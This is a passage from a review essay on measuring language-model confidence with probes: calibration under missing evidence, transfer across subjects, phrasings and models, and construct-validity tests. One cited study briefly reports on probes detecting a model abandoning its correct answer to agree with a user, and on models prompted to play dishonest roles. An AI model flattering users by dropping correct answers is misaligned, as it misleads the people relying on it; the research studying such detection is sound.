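| History and physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

SuffiCE's confidence barely changed with the X-ray and rose by about 15 decibans with the biopsy. It was too high with the history alone, but confidence without training was close to 1 throughout.

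The untrained model's confidence could also rise when it should have stayed low. In some MuSiQue questions, each paragraph supplies a fact that the model needs in order to use the next one. Given two of the three paragraphs, the untrained model answered correctly only 6% of the time, but its confidence reached 0.71. SuffiCE's confidence was 0.16. The untrained model's confidence seems to have followed the amount of relevant evidence, which is closer to Keynes's weight than to the chance of being correct.

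To test whether the varied evidence caused the improvement, the team trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete evidence only. On MuSiQue, this version had a change correlation of 0.532, compared with 0.389 for the rescaled output probability and 0.666 for SuffiCE, so it achieved about half of the improvement. On MIMIC, it achieved none. Learning which problems are hard can therefore help a model respond to missing evidence, but not reliably.

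The model that judges the evidence can be different from the one that answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict the success rates of Kimi K2.6. On all three datasets, Qwen's Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi's own trained estimate.

### Weighing experiments in biology

SuffiCE predicts whether a model will answer correctly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ask models for the probability that a scientific hypothesis is true. This is closer to asking how strong the world's evidence for a claim is, although the correct answer comes from an experiment rather than an expert panel.

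Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 training hypotheses about how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants influence human traits. One hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes results showing that the drug reduced the gene's activity in lung cancer cells but increased it in skin cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 such results, but not the result of the experiment that tests the hypothesis. In this example, that experiment supported the hypothesis.

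Half of the hypotheses are supported, so always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.250. The team tested two leading models of mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and trained versions, called Ibis0, of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows averages over the three fields.

| Model | Source of the probability | Brier | Brier, rescaled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Stated in text | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
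| Claude Opus 5 | Stated in text | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | Stated in text | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | Stated in text | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with written reasoning | Stated in text | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0 classifier | Trained output on hidden states | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

The probabilities the leading models gave scored worse than a constant 0.5, even though the models ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well. The probabilities were mostly too low. One likely reason is that positive results are rare in two of the three sources, at about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene tests, while half of the benchmark's hypotheses are supported. A model that started from the usual rates would therefore start too low. Claude Opus 5's scores fit this explanation. They were worse for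 drugs (0.338) and genes (0.292) than for genetic variants (0.202), where positive results are common in the source. However, telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

Two of the Ibis0 models were trained with reinforcement learning. They state a probability p in text and receive a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. This reward is a form of the Brier score, so it is strictly proper. After its probabilities are rescaled, Claude Opus 5 is within 0.01 of the better of the two, so most of the gain over the leading models came from putting the probabilities on the right scale. Rescaling requires experiments with known outcomes from the same field, which a scientist trying a new kind of experiment may not have.

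The Ibis0 classifier resembles a probe on the last token's hidden state, but its training changed the whole network. Its success therefore doesn't show that the original model's hidden states contained the same information.

The classifier's good scores are also a poor measure of how well it uses evidence. For genetic variants, where it had its best Brier score, it gave the correct verdict an average probability of 0.729 before it received any evidence, and 16 results raised this by only 0.050. For the genes that cancer cells need, the average probability started near 0.5 and rose by 0.181. The high starting probability for genetic variants may come partly from training, since about half of the test experiments in that field also appeared as evidence for other hypotheses in the training or validation data. When Igoe and colleagues removed these cases, the results hardly changed.

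### Overreaction and the order of evidence

Igoe and colleagues tested the changes themselves by revealing the results for each hypothesis one at a time and recording how many decibans each result moved the model's probability. If a model weighs evidence correctly, then among hypotheses with the same starting probability, those that moved up 10 decibans should have ten times the actual odds of being supported as those that didn't move.

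The team sorted the moves into five groups by size, compared the share of supported hypotheses in each group with the share in the group closest to zero, and did this separately for different starting probabilities. It then fitted a line through the results:

actual change in log-odds = β × change in the model's log-odds

A β of 1 means the moves are the right size. Below 1, the model overreacts, and above 1 it underreacts. The comparison holds the starting probability fixed, so it doesn't penalise a model for starting too low.

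Every model overreacted to changes in the evidence. Qwen3 without written reasoning had a β of 0.13, so when it moved from 0.50 to 0.91, the outcomes justified a move only to about 0.57. Training raised β to 0.89 for the Ibis0 model without written reasoning, the only model whose 95% interval included 1. The leading models were between these two. The classifier's β was only 0.41, despite its better Brier score and AUROC.

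These values partly hide and partly exaggerate the difference between the classifier and the models that write their probabilities. The test leaves out moves of exactly zero, which made up 68% of all moves for the Ibis0 model with a β of 0.89 but only 1% for the classifier. A model that often repeats the same number could be missing weak evidence, and β would not show it. Chance variation in the sampled text also pushes β towards zero for the models that write their answers, but not for the classifier, so those models may overreact less than their values suggest.

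Two further tests change only how the evidence is presented. In one, the team placed a strong supporting result at different positions among ten. The order shouldn't matter, but the classifier's probability was about 1.0 deciban higher when the strong result came first, the largest effect of any model. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

In the other test, the team took a supporting result, reversed its direction to make an opposing one, and compared the effect of showing both with the sum of their separate effects. The difference averaged 7.5 decibans for the untrained Qwen3, 4.2 for the classifier, about 1 for the two Ibis0 models that state probabilities, and 0.3 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Matching the sum is a weaker requirement of good reasoning than ignoring order, because weights only have to add up when the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis.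 A scientist who sees two opposite results for the same gene, for example, might reasonably trust both less. For evidence that isn't independent, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues define a version in which the weight of one piece depends on what is already known.

The team also used the classifier to choose which experiment to reveal next, by estimating how much each result would reduce the classifier's uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way reduced that uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 bits when a model simply picked one. This comparison favours the method, because the classifier both guided the choice and measured its value. When measured by the probability given to the correct verdict, the method did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose.

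### Tests of probes on unchanged models

None of these results come from a probe in the strict sense, meaning one that leaves the model unchanged. Li and colleagues compare SuffiCE with six earlier ways of estimating confidence, including P(IK) and probes applied before the model answers. None of the six had been tested on whether changes in confidence match changes in success rate for the same problem. When Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from forecasting prompts, they compared changes in the probe's output with the model's stated probability, not with how often the forecasts came true.

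Researchers have tested probes on a simpler task, detecting whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, scored questions along a direction in the model's hidden states, much as Armstrong and colleagues scored answers. They built candidate directions from answerable and unanswerable questions at many layers and positions, then chose the one that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state. On Llama 3 8B, the score's average F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 83.7%, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary probe.

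The direction also affects behaviour, since adding enough of it made the model decline to answer in 96% of cases. But the score has no fixed scale, and the best threshold between answerable and unanswerable questions differed between question sets. The labels are also only yes or no, so the test can't show whether the score changes by a suitable amount when half of the necessary evidence is present.

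In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that probes respond to the evidence itself. They showed six open models each MuSiQue question twice, once with all the necessary paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by a similar but unhelpful paragraph. Every question appears in both groups, so a probe that recognised only hard questions would do no better than chance. A word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.48, which is about chance. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0, a different set of questions about passages, had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 on these pairs.

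The same team found that such probes failed when information arrived gradually. In 423 conversations, a user revealed the conditions of a task one message at a time. For three of the four models tested, the probes had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked best on single questions, so the readings often moved the wrong way. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information.

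Probes trained on the conversations themselves had AUROCs of about 0.93, but a classifier that counted the words in the user's messages did just as well, so the result doesn't show that the probes detected more than the wording.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, took readings from Qwen3.5-9B with and without passages that support the answer. Their correctness detector, which combines hidden states with token probabilities and other internal signals, had an AUROC of 0.839 without the passages and 0.932 with them. The team trained a separate detector for each setting and reported how well it ranked answers, but not whether it was calibrated, so the difference in log-odds between the two readings can't be assumed to measure the weight of the passage as evidence. The model may also give a different answer once it has the passage,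 and then the two readings are about different claims.

A reading can also change before any evidence arrives. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that ask a teacher questions while solving problems. It reports that a probe predicted final success best from the hidden states before and after the model's question, even without the teacher's reply. Anyone who compares readings from before and after a reply would need to separate the effect of asking from the effect of the answer.

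Probes don't always find a usable signal. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) trained a small network to read an image-and-text model's internal states and predict whether a question was answerable. The network had an AUROC of 0.77 on its training questions but only 0.51 on new ones.

The evidence states from SuffiCE would allow a more direct test of probes. A researcher could train a probe on some of the problems, without changing the answering model, and take readings on the others as paragraphs are added. If the readings rose with every relevant paragraph, as the untrained output probability did, the probe would be tracking the amount of evidence. If they stayed low until the model had the paragraph it needed, then rose about as much as the model's success rate, the probe would be tracking the chance of a correct answer.

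## Whether calibration carries over to new subjects, phrasings and models

A probe whose readings respond correctly to evidence on one set of problems could still give misleading numbers on another. Calibration depends on both the readings and the set of questions, so a probe can lose it when the questions change, even if the probe and the model stay the same.

### The same probe at a different base rate

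Suppose a probe gives only two readings, 0.875 and 0.25. A team validates it on 1,000 trivia answers, 700 of them right. The probe gives the higher reading to 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A company then uses the probe on questions about its products, where only 400 of the model's 1,000 answers are right. The probe still gives the higher reading to the same shares of right and wrong answers.

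| Reading | Right, trivia | Right, product questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 630 of 720 (87.5%) | 360 of 540 (66.7%) |
| 0.25 | 70 of 280 (25%) | 40 of 460 (8.7%) |

The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.19, although the AUROC is 0.80 on both sets. Since only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed, one shift repairs every reading:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of new base rate − log-odds of old base rate

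Here the shift is −1.25, which turns 0.875 into 0.667 and 0.25 into 0.087. But the correction fails if the share of right or wrong answers that get each reading also changes on the new questions. If the probe gave the higher reading to 60% of the wrong product answers, only half of the answers with that reading would be right, so the shifted reading of 0.667 would still be too high. The AUROC would also fall to 0.65.

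Both problems can arise when a probe moves between languages. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes on models' answers to French questions and applied them to the same questions in five other languages. For Qwen3 8B on a set of general questions called MKQA, the AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish but 0.64 in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese answers reached 0.87, so the hidden states contained information that the French probe missed.

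Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance, while calibration depends more on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. Their largest calibration failure doesn't fit this explanation. On a second question set, the calibration error was 0.16 in French and 0.42 in Russian, although Qwen's accuracy fell only from 27% to 22%. That drop is too small to cause so large an error, so the readings themselves must have become too high.

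The trivia probe from Xi and colleagues is a similar case. Its readings on mathematics were about 0.40 too low, which they link to the higher share of right answers there (94%, compared with 73% on trivia). But a calibrated probe with the same Brier score on trivia would give right answers an average reading of about 0.89 and wrong ones about 0.30. If those averages stayed the same on mathematics, the higher share of right answers would make its readings only about 0.09 too low.

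### New subjects

Results for new subjects vary widely. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carry over reasonably well between question sets in one domain, but not consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on two new sources, but its calibration error on one of them was about three times that on the original test questions. Tayebi Arasteh's clinical probes did no better than chance under a new grading framework. A classifier that Igoe and colleagues trained on two fields of biology stayed calibrated in a third but ranked hypotheses much less well there. This was an easy test of calibration because all three fields had a base rate of 50%.

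Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics in the training and test sets. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. The training changed the models and added a linear output, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of only 0.04 with the probability they gave to the correct option, compared with 0.73 for the trained confidence.

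The team then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answer, which measures how far its probabilities concentrate on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / ln(M)

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whichever option is correct. Its accuracy, meaning the probability it gives to the correct option, is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

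On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predicted accuracy on those questions never fell below 25%, the score for guessing, even when the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more than accuracy. Yax and colleagues measured how far each test question was in meaning from the 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely the trained confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). One explanation is that a model can assess how concentrated its probabilities are on any question, but needs marked examples from a topic to learn whether it gets that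 topic wrong.

The clearest examples of confidence following accuracy all come from arithmetic, where the test problems were similar to the training problems in difficulty and form. Arithmetic itself is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on arithmetic too.

A reading that follows consistency can still be calibrated. If 85% of a subject's answers with a consistency of 0.88 are right, the correct reading for them is 0.85. But that share will be lower in subjects where the model has learned many misconceptions, so the conversion from consistency to probability has to be refitted for each subject. The study relies mainly on correlations, which ignore scale, so it doesn't show how large the calibration errors become.

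Confidence training can still help somewhat in new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to give their confidence both before and after reasoning. At both model sizes tested, they had lower calibration error on difficult science questions and on trivia than the best method that gives a single confidence. However, the paper describes calibration on new kinds of question as challenging.

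### New phrasings

The text around an answer can change its score even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and computed the answer's probability after different prompts, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers would not score lower just for their length.

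| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Output probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The original prompt, which had produced the answers, asked for a best guess and a probability. The two calibration errors in the first column are almost equal, but the probabilities were off in opposite directions. After the bare question, the output probability averaged 0.149 overall, and its average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above the accuracy in all 20. A rescaling fitted with one prompt did not work with the other.

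The prompt also affected which signal ranked answers better. Stated confidence did better than output probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt, so the choice of prompt could determine which signal looks better in a study. Most of this change came from the instruction, and even a request for a short guess had a large effect. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes the single word "Hartford" improbable even when it is the model's answer.

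Stated confidence depended on how the answer was worded. Kim and Kang supplied correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, and the models' confidence in the two differed by 0.114 on average. Across all the question sets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one.

Kim and Kang did not test probes. A model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so those states must also change with the prompt, but a probe might be insensitive to the changes or amplify them.

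Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether hidden states still separate true from false statements when the form of the statements changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences in the style of Yoda, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by how low a probability the model gave their words. Most of the ten models showed a similar decline, although it was very slight for Gemma 3 4B. On an exam-style question set, the AUROC fell about as fast for questions the model normally answered correctly.

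The team trained new probes on the altered statements, and these still extracted less information about truth, so the decline did not come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. Negation, however, did not worsen the nonlinear probes' performance. Earlier failures on negated statements may therefore have come from how researchers trained the probes rather than from a lack of information in the hidden states.

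This is strong evidence about damaged or unusual text, but weaker about ordinary rewording. A typo in a name or a poor translation can remove information that a human reader would also need. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, because paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ enough from ordinary text are hard to generate.

Giving the model the same instruction with every statement can make probe readings more comparable across types of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on one type of arithmetic statement carried over only weakly to simple facts when the prompts contained just the statements. When the prompts also asked the model to judge whether each statement was true, the probe's average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. Probes still did poorly on harder tasks, even with such instructions.

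### New models

A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model, so each new model needs its own probe, and the new model's hidden states may contain little usable signal. The table shows how strongly Carmichael's probe readings still correlated with each model's prediction errors after he controlled for the output probability and the length of the hidden state. He treats correlations up to 0.15 as too weak to be usable.

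| Model | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |

The two Pythia models were trained on the same text. The larger one had a correlation of 0.314 after about 2 billion tokens of training, but later lost most of the signal. A developer who validated a probe on an early version could therefore find that a new probe on the finished model picks up a much weaker signal.

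Carmichael's results support a weaker claim than his conclusion that a model's architecture determines whether the signal survives. All the Pythia models that lost the signal had 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. No other Pythia model had 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of depth and head count can't be separated. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and hidden-state entries but very different correlations, so their training must also matter.

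A low correlation in this test doesn't rule out a useful probe for factual claims. Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest correlation in the table, but in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* its hidden states improved predictions on two sets of factual questions by more than 20 percentage points. Carmichael's probes had a different task, predicting next-token errors on Wikipedia text.

Further training can also change what a probe detects in the same model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, then tested whether the probes could detect when a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. Using a probe's reading as a training signal may also change what the reading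 means.

### Equally accurate instruments can disagree

Even with the subject, prompt and model fixed, two probes can pass the same validation and disagree about individual claims. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) demonstrates this problem with two linear models trained to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. When tested on data from a later period, the models had similar errors, calibration and sensitivity to added noise, but the difference between their outputs changed systematically with the true temperature.

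Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if every version that the training procedure could legitimately produce gives about the same result for the same observation, in every setting where the quantity keeps its meaning. Accuracy and calibration do not guarantee stability, because each describes only one version at a time. The thermometer example shows that versions can disagree, but it does not show how often they do, because the sensor sets were chosen to differ.

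The same thing could happen with claims. Suppose probe A responds only to whether the subject is familiar, and probe B responds only to whether the answer is firmly worded. A team tests both probes on 400 answers, split into four groups of 100.

| Subject | Wording | Right | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Firm | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Familiar | Hesitant | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar | Firm | 70% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
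| Unfamiliar | Hesitant | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both probes are perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score and AUROC, but their estimates differ by 0.4 on half of the answers. If a new set contained only hesitant answers about familiar subjects, probe A's estimates would be slightly too high and probe B's far too low.

Two probes can give different readings for the same claim and both be calibrated, because the claim's chance of being correct depends on which other answers count as similar to it. Both readings may be useful forecasts, but neither can be treated as the one correct measure of support.

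Žliobaitė recommends training several versions, comparing their outputs, and preferring a more stable version even if it is slightly less accurate. The versions need to differ in more than their random starting values. When Carmichael changed only those, the rank correlation between different probes' readings was 0.998 for Llama 3.2 3B, even though the probes had almost no signal to read in that model. A more demanding comparison would also vary the layer, the token position and the training questions.

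### Recalibration, varied training and a validated range

The simplest response to these problems is to recalibrate for each use. Kim and Kang recommend this for output probabilities, with any threshold set in the context where people will use the score. If only the base rate has changed, a small sample may be enough for a rough correction. Suppose the company marks 100 product answers and finds 40 right. The true base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the correct value for the probe's higher reading could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.75. Recalibration also can't help if the score no longer tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. For open scientific questions, the marked answers it needs may take years to arrive.

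Training on more varied data could help with ranking. The probes from Ying and colleagues carried over well among five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, but this doesn't show that it would work on a kind missing from its training data. A stricter test would leave one kind out of training at a time.

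The same team found that a measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data. But a researcher can compute it only after training a probe on the new domain, which requires the labeled answers that a transferable probe is supposed to make unnecessary.

A third option is to report when a claim lies outside the range where the probe has been validated. The distance measure from Yax and colleagues could serve as a first check, although its correlation of 0.49 means that distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in whether confidence follows accuracy or consistency. A check based on improbable text would have missed the failure in the tests by Haller and colleagues, where translation made true and false statements much harder to separate without making the text less probable to the model.

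Checking the questions alone can't reliably reveal a change in the base rate of correct answers. The company's product questions might closely resemble its validation questions, yet the model might get fewer of them right, for example because the products have changed since the model was trained. To notice this, the company would have to keep marking a sample of answers for as long as it uses the probe.

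## Tests a reading must pass to count as a measurement

A calibrated probe can still measure something other than support. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, and a probe displays "92% supported" next to the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin". The probe's makers say this number measures how well the record supports the sentence. But records mention penicillin more often than any other drug allergy, so the probe might be responding to a familiar phrase rather than to this patient's entries. If most such sentences are right, a calibration test wouldn't reveal the difference.

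Researchers have proposed several sets of tests that could show whether a reading counts as a measurement. Most of these tests come from work on related questions, such as whether a model has beliefs or which of its parts cause a behaviour, and not all of them suit a measure of support.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements that a pattern in the hidden states must meet to count as belief-like. A pattern can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table lists, for each requirement, something other than a belief that could also meet it.

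| Requirement | What the reading has to do | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right where the model should know the answer | A pattern for "true and easy to check online" |
| Coherence | Obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | A pattern for "most people believe this" |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way across subjects | A pattern for familiar names |
| Use | Guide what the model writes | A tendency to decline questions |

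To test whether a model uses a hidden state, researchers could push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model relies on that state, it should then be more likely to recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

The requirements rule out more together than any one does alone. A probe for popular opinion may be coherent, but it fails on accuracy once the test includes myths such as the one about sugar. Accuracy can only be tested on claims whose truth is settled, so Herrmann and Levinstein leave out claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". Readers would especially want a measure of support for these claims.

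Two of the requirements also need to change before they fit support. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable, meaning that they fit the model's evidence, instead of accurate. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain a model's success. A measure of evidence in the prompt should require reasonableness instead. If a clerk has entered a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record, the claim that this patient has the allergy is false but well supported by the record, and the probe should give it a high reading.

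The coherence test needs a similar change. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, but a record that doesn't mention allergies supports neither "The patient is allergic to penicillin" nor "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", so both should get a low reading.

Herrmann and Levinstein also left open how a model's beliefs should change as it learns new things during a conversation. A measure of evidence in the prompt needs a standard for this, such as evidence-state calibration.

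### The parts of construct validity

Psychologists can't compare a personality score with the personality itself, so they collect several kinds of indirect evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds, and each has a counterpart for the hospital's probe.

Content validity means that a test covers every important aspect of what it measures. The hospital's test should include allergies that one entry states outright, allergies that can be inferred only by combining two entries, and cases where entries conflict, such as when a later skin test was negative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

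Convergent validity means that the readings rise and fall with other measures of the same thing, such as pharmacists' judgements of whether the record supports each sentence. Discriminant validity means that the readings don't depend on related but different things, such as how common an allergy is. Predictive validity means that the readings predict a later outcome, such as whether a pharmacist corrects the sentence the next day.

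Developers of language model benchmarks often provide little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks. About 53% of the benchmark papers gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover probes, but probe studies often take their marked questions from such benchmarks.

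High accuracy is especially poor evidence of discriminant validity, as two simple scores show:

score A = T

score B = T + 0.5 × N

Here T is 1 if the record supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and N is 1 if the allergy is common. Score B gives supported sentences 1 or 1.5 and unsupported ones 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every supported sentence above every unsupported one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only score B changes when the allergy becomes more common and the support stays the same.

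*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses this argument and shows that real probes behave like score B. In one experiment, probes learned to tell whether a restaurant review praised the service. In 90% of the training reviews, the opinions of the service and the food agreed. For Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes had statistically equivalent AUROCs. Klein then gave the probes reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. This moved the service reading by an average of 54% of the gap between good and bad service for the least sensitive probe and 83% for the most sensitive. For Gemma 2 9B, the range was 25% to 63%. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had little effect.

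All the most accurate probes responded fully when the opinion of the service changed, so a test of convergent validity would not have identified the better ones. AUROC did not reliably identify them either, because its rank correlation with sensitivity to the irrelevant property ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across Klein's experiments.

Most of the problem came from the training data. When opinions of food and service were unrelated in training, the food edits moved the most accurate Qwen probes by only 2% to 28% of the gap. Klein also made first-person wording correlate with negative product reviews in the training set, and the probes learned to respond to the wording, although the two are unrelated in ordinary reviews. A hospital's probe could pick up an accidental pattern in its training records.

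Klein's partial remedy is to choose the probe that does best on cases where the two properties disagree. For Qwen, this reduced the effect of food edits from 69% of the gap to 54%, while AUROC fell by only 0.012. When Klein also included probes with the food direction removed, the effect fell to 34%. The exact sizes are uncertain because the two language models that screened the edits accepted only 41% of the 210 food edits, but the differences between equally accurate probes are large.

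### Control tasks and simple probes

A flexible probe can memorise its training labels instead of reading the property from the hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend checking for this with a control task, a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and calculates

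selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The hospital could toss a coin for each of 200 drugs and label every sentence about that drug with the result. A probe can predict these labels for new sentences only by memorising each drug's label. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on the real task. If it is also right 85% of the time on this control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising which drugs usually appear in supported sentences could explain most of its success on the real task. If it is right 55% of the time on the control task, memorisation is a much less likely explanation.

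High selectivity doesn't rule out Klein's problem. The hidden states may contain information about how familiar a drug is, and a probe could read that without memorising anything.

Barez and colleagues also recommend using the simplest probe that works. They cite work showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to carry out a chosen algorithm. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed evaluating probes by minimum description length, which penalizes a probe's complexity as well as its errors. A property that a simple probe can read accurately therefore scores better than one that requires a complex probe.

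Linear probes can miss information that the hidden states encode nonlinearly. In Haller and colleagues' tests, for example, nonlinear probes handled negation. If a linear probe fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

The survey's other standards are to report results for every layer, not just the best one; to repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits; and to test whether the model uses the information, keeping that question separate from whether a probe can read it.

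### What interventions add

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three kinds, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims of association are about whether two things occur together. Claims about interventions are about what happens when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before.

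A probe's accuracy is evidence of association. It would show the hospital that a classifier can predict from layer 20 whether the record supports a sentence, but not that the model represents support there, or that it would have left out the penicillin sentence if that layer's state had been different.

Joshi and colleagues also ask whether the evidence can distinguish between competing explanations. If every supported sentence in the hospital's data concerned a common allergy, more data of the same kind could never show whether the probe reads support or how common the allergy is. Klein's edits can show this because they change one property without changing the other.

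In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to loose terminology rather than unreliable findings. The count depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes".

One way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction w from the hidden state h:

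new h = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) × w

If the hospital's model then invents more allergies, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the model may still have the same information in another form, so the test doesn't show that the information was unused.

Researchers can also add the direction instead of removing it. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along its probes' directions and had another model judge pairs of the resulting replies. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, the judge became more accurate as the steering became stronger, as expected if the probes had found directions related to the concepts.

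Steering with a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the direction is mislabelled. For example, a direction that detects plans for cyberattacks, and changes those plans when researchers steer with it, might respond to any long technical plan, including plans for ordinary software. To find out, researchers have to test it on harmless plans that resemble the harmful ones.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a successful intervention supports a particular mechanism only under certain assumptions, for example that the intervention didn't produce its effect through some other route. They want every paper with a causal claim to say that the claim is causal, explain what supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

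Lin and Liu searched ten papers for a section that states such assumptions and found none. Five papers treated a validation score as causal evidence by itself, and three partly did. One person coded these papers, and the sample was not random. In a second audit, two coders found no such section in 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether the main text has one. They also agreed little on whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence that papers omit these sections, although it can't show how common the omission is.

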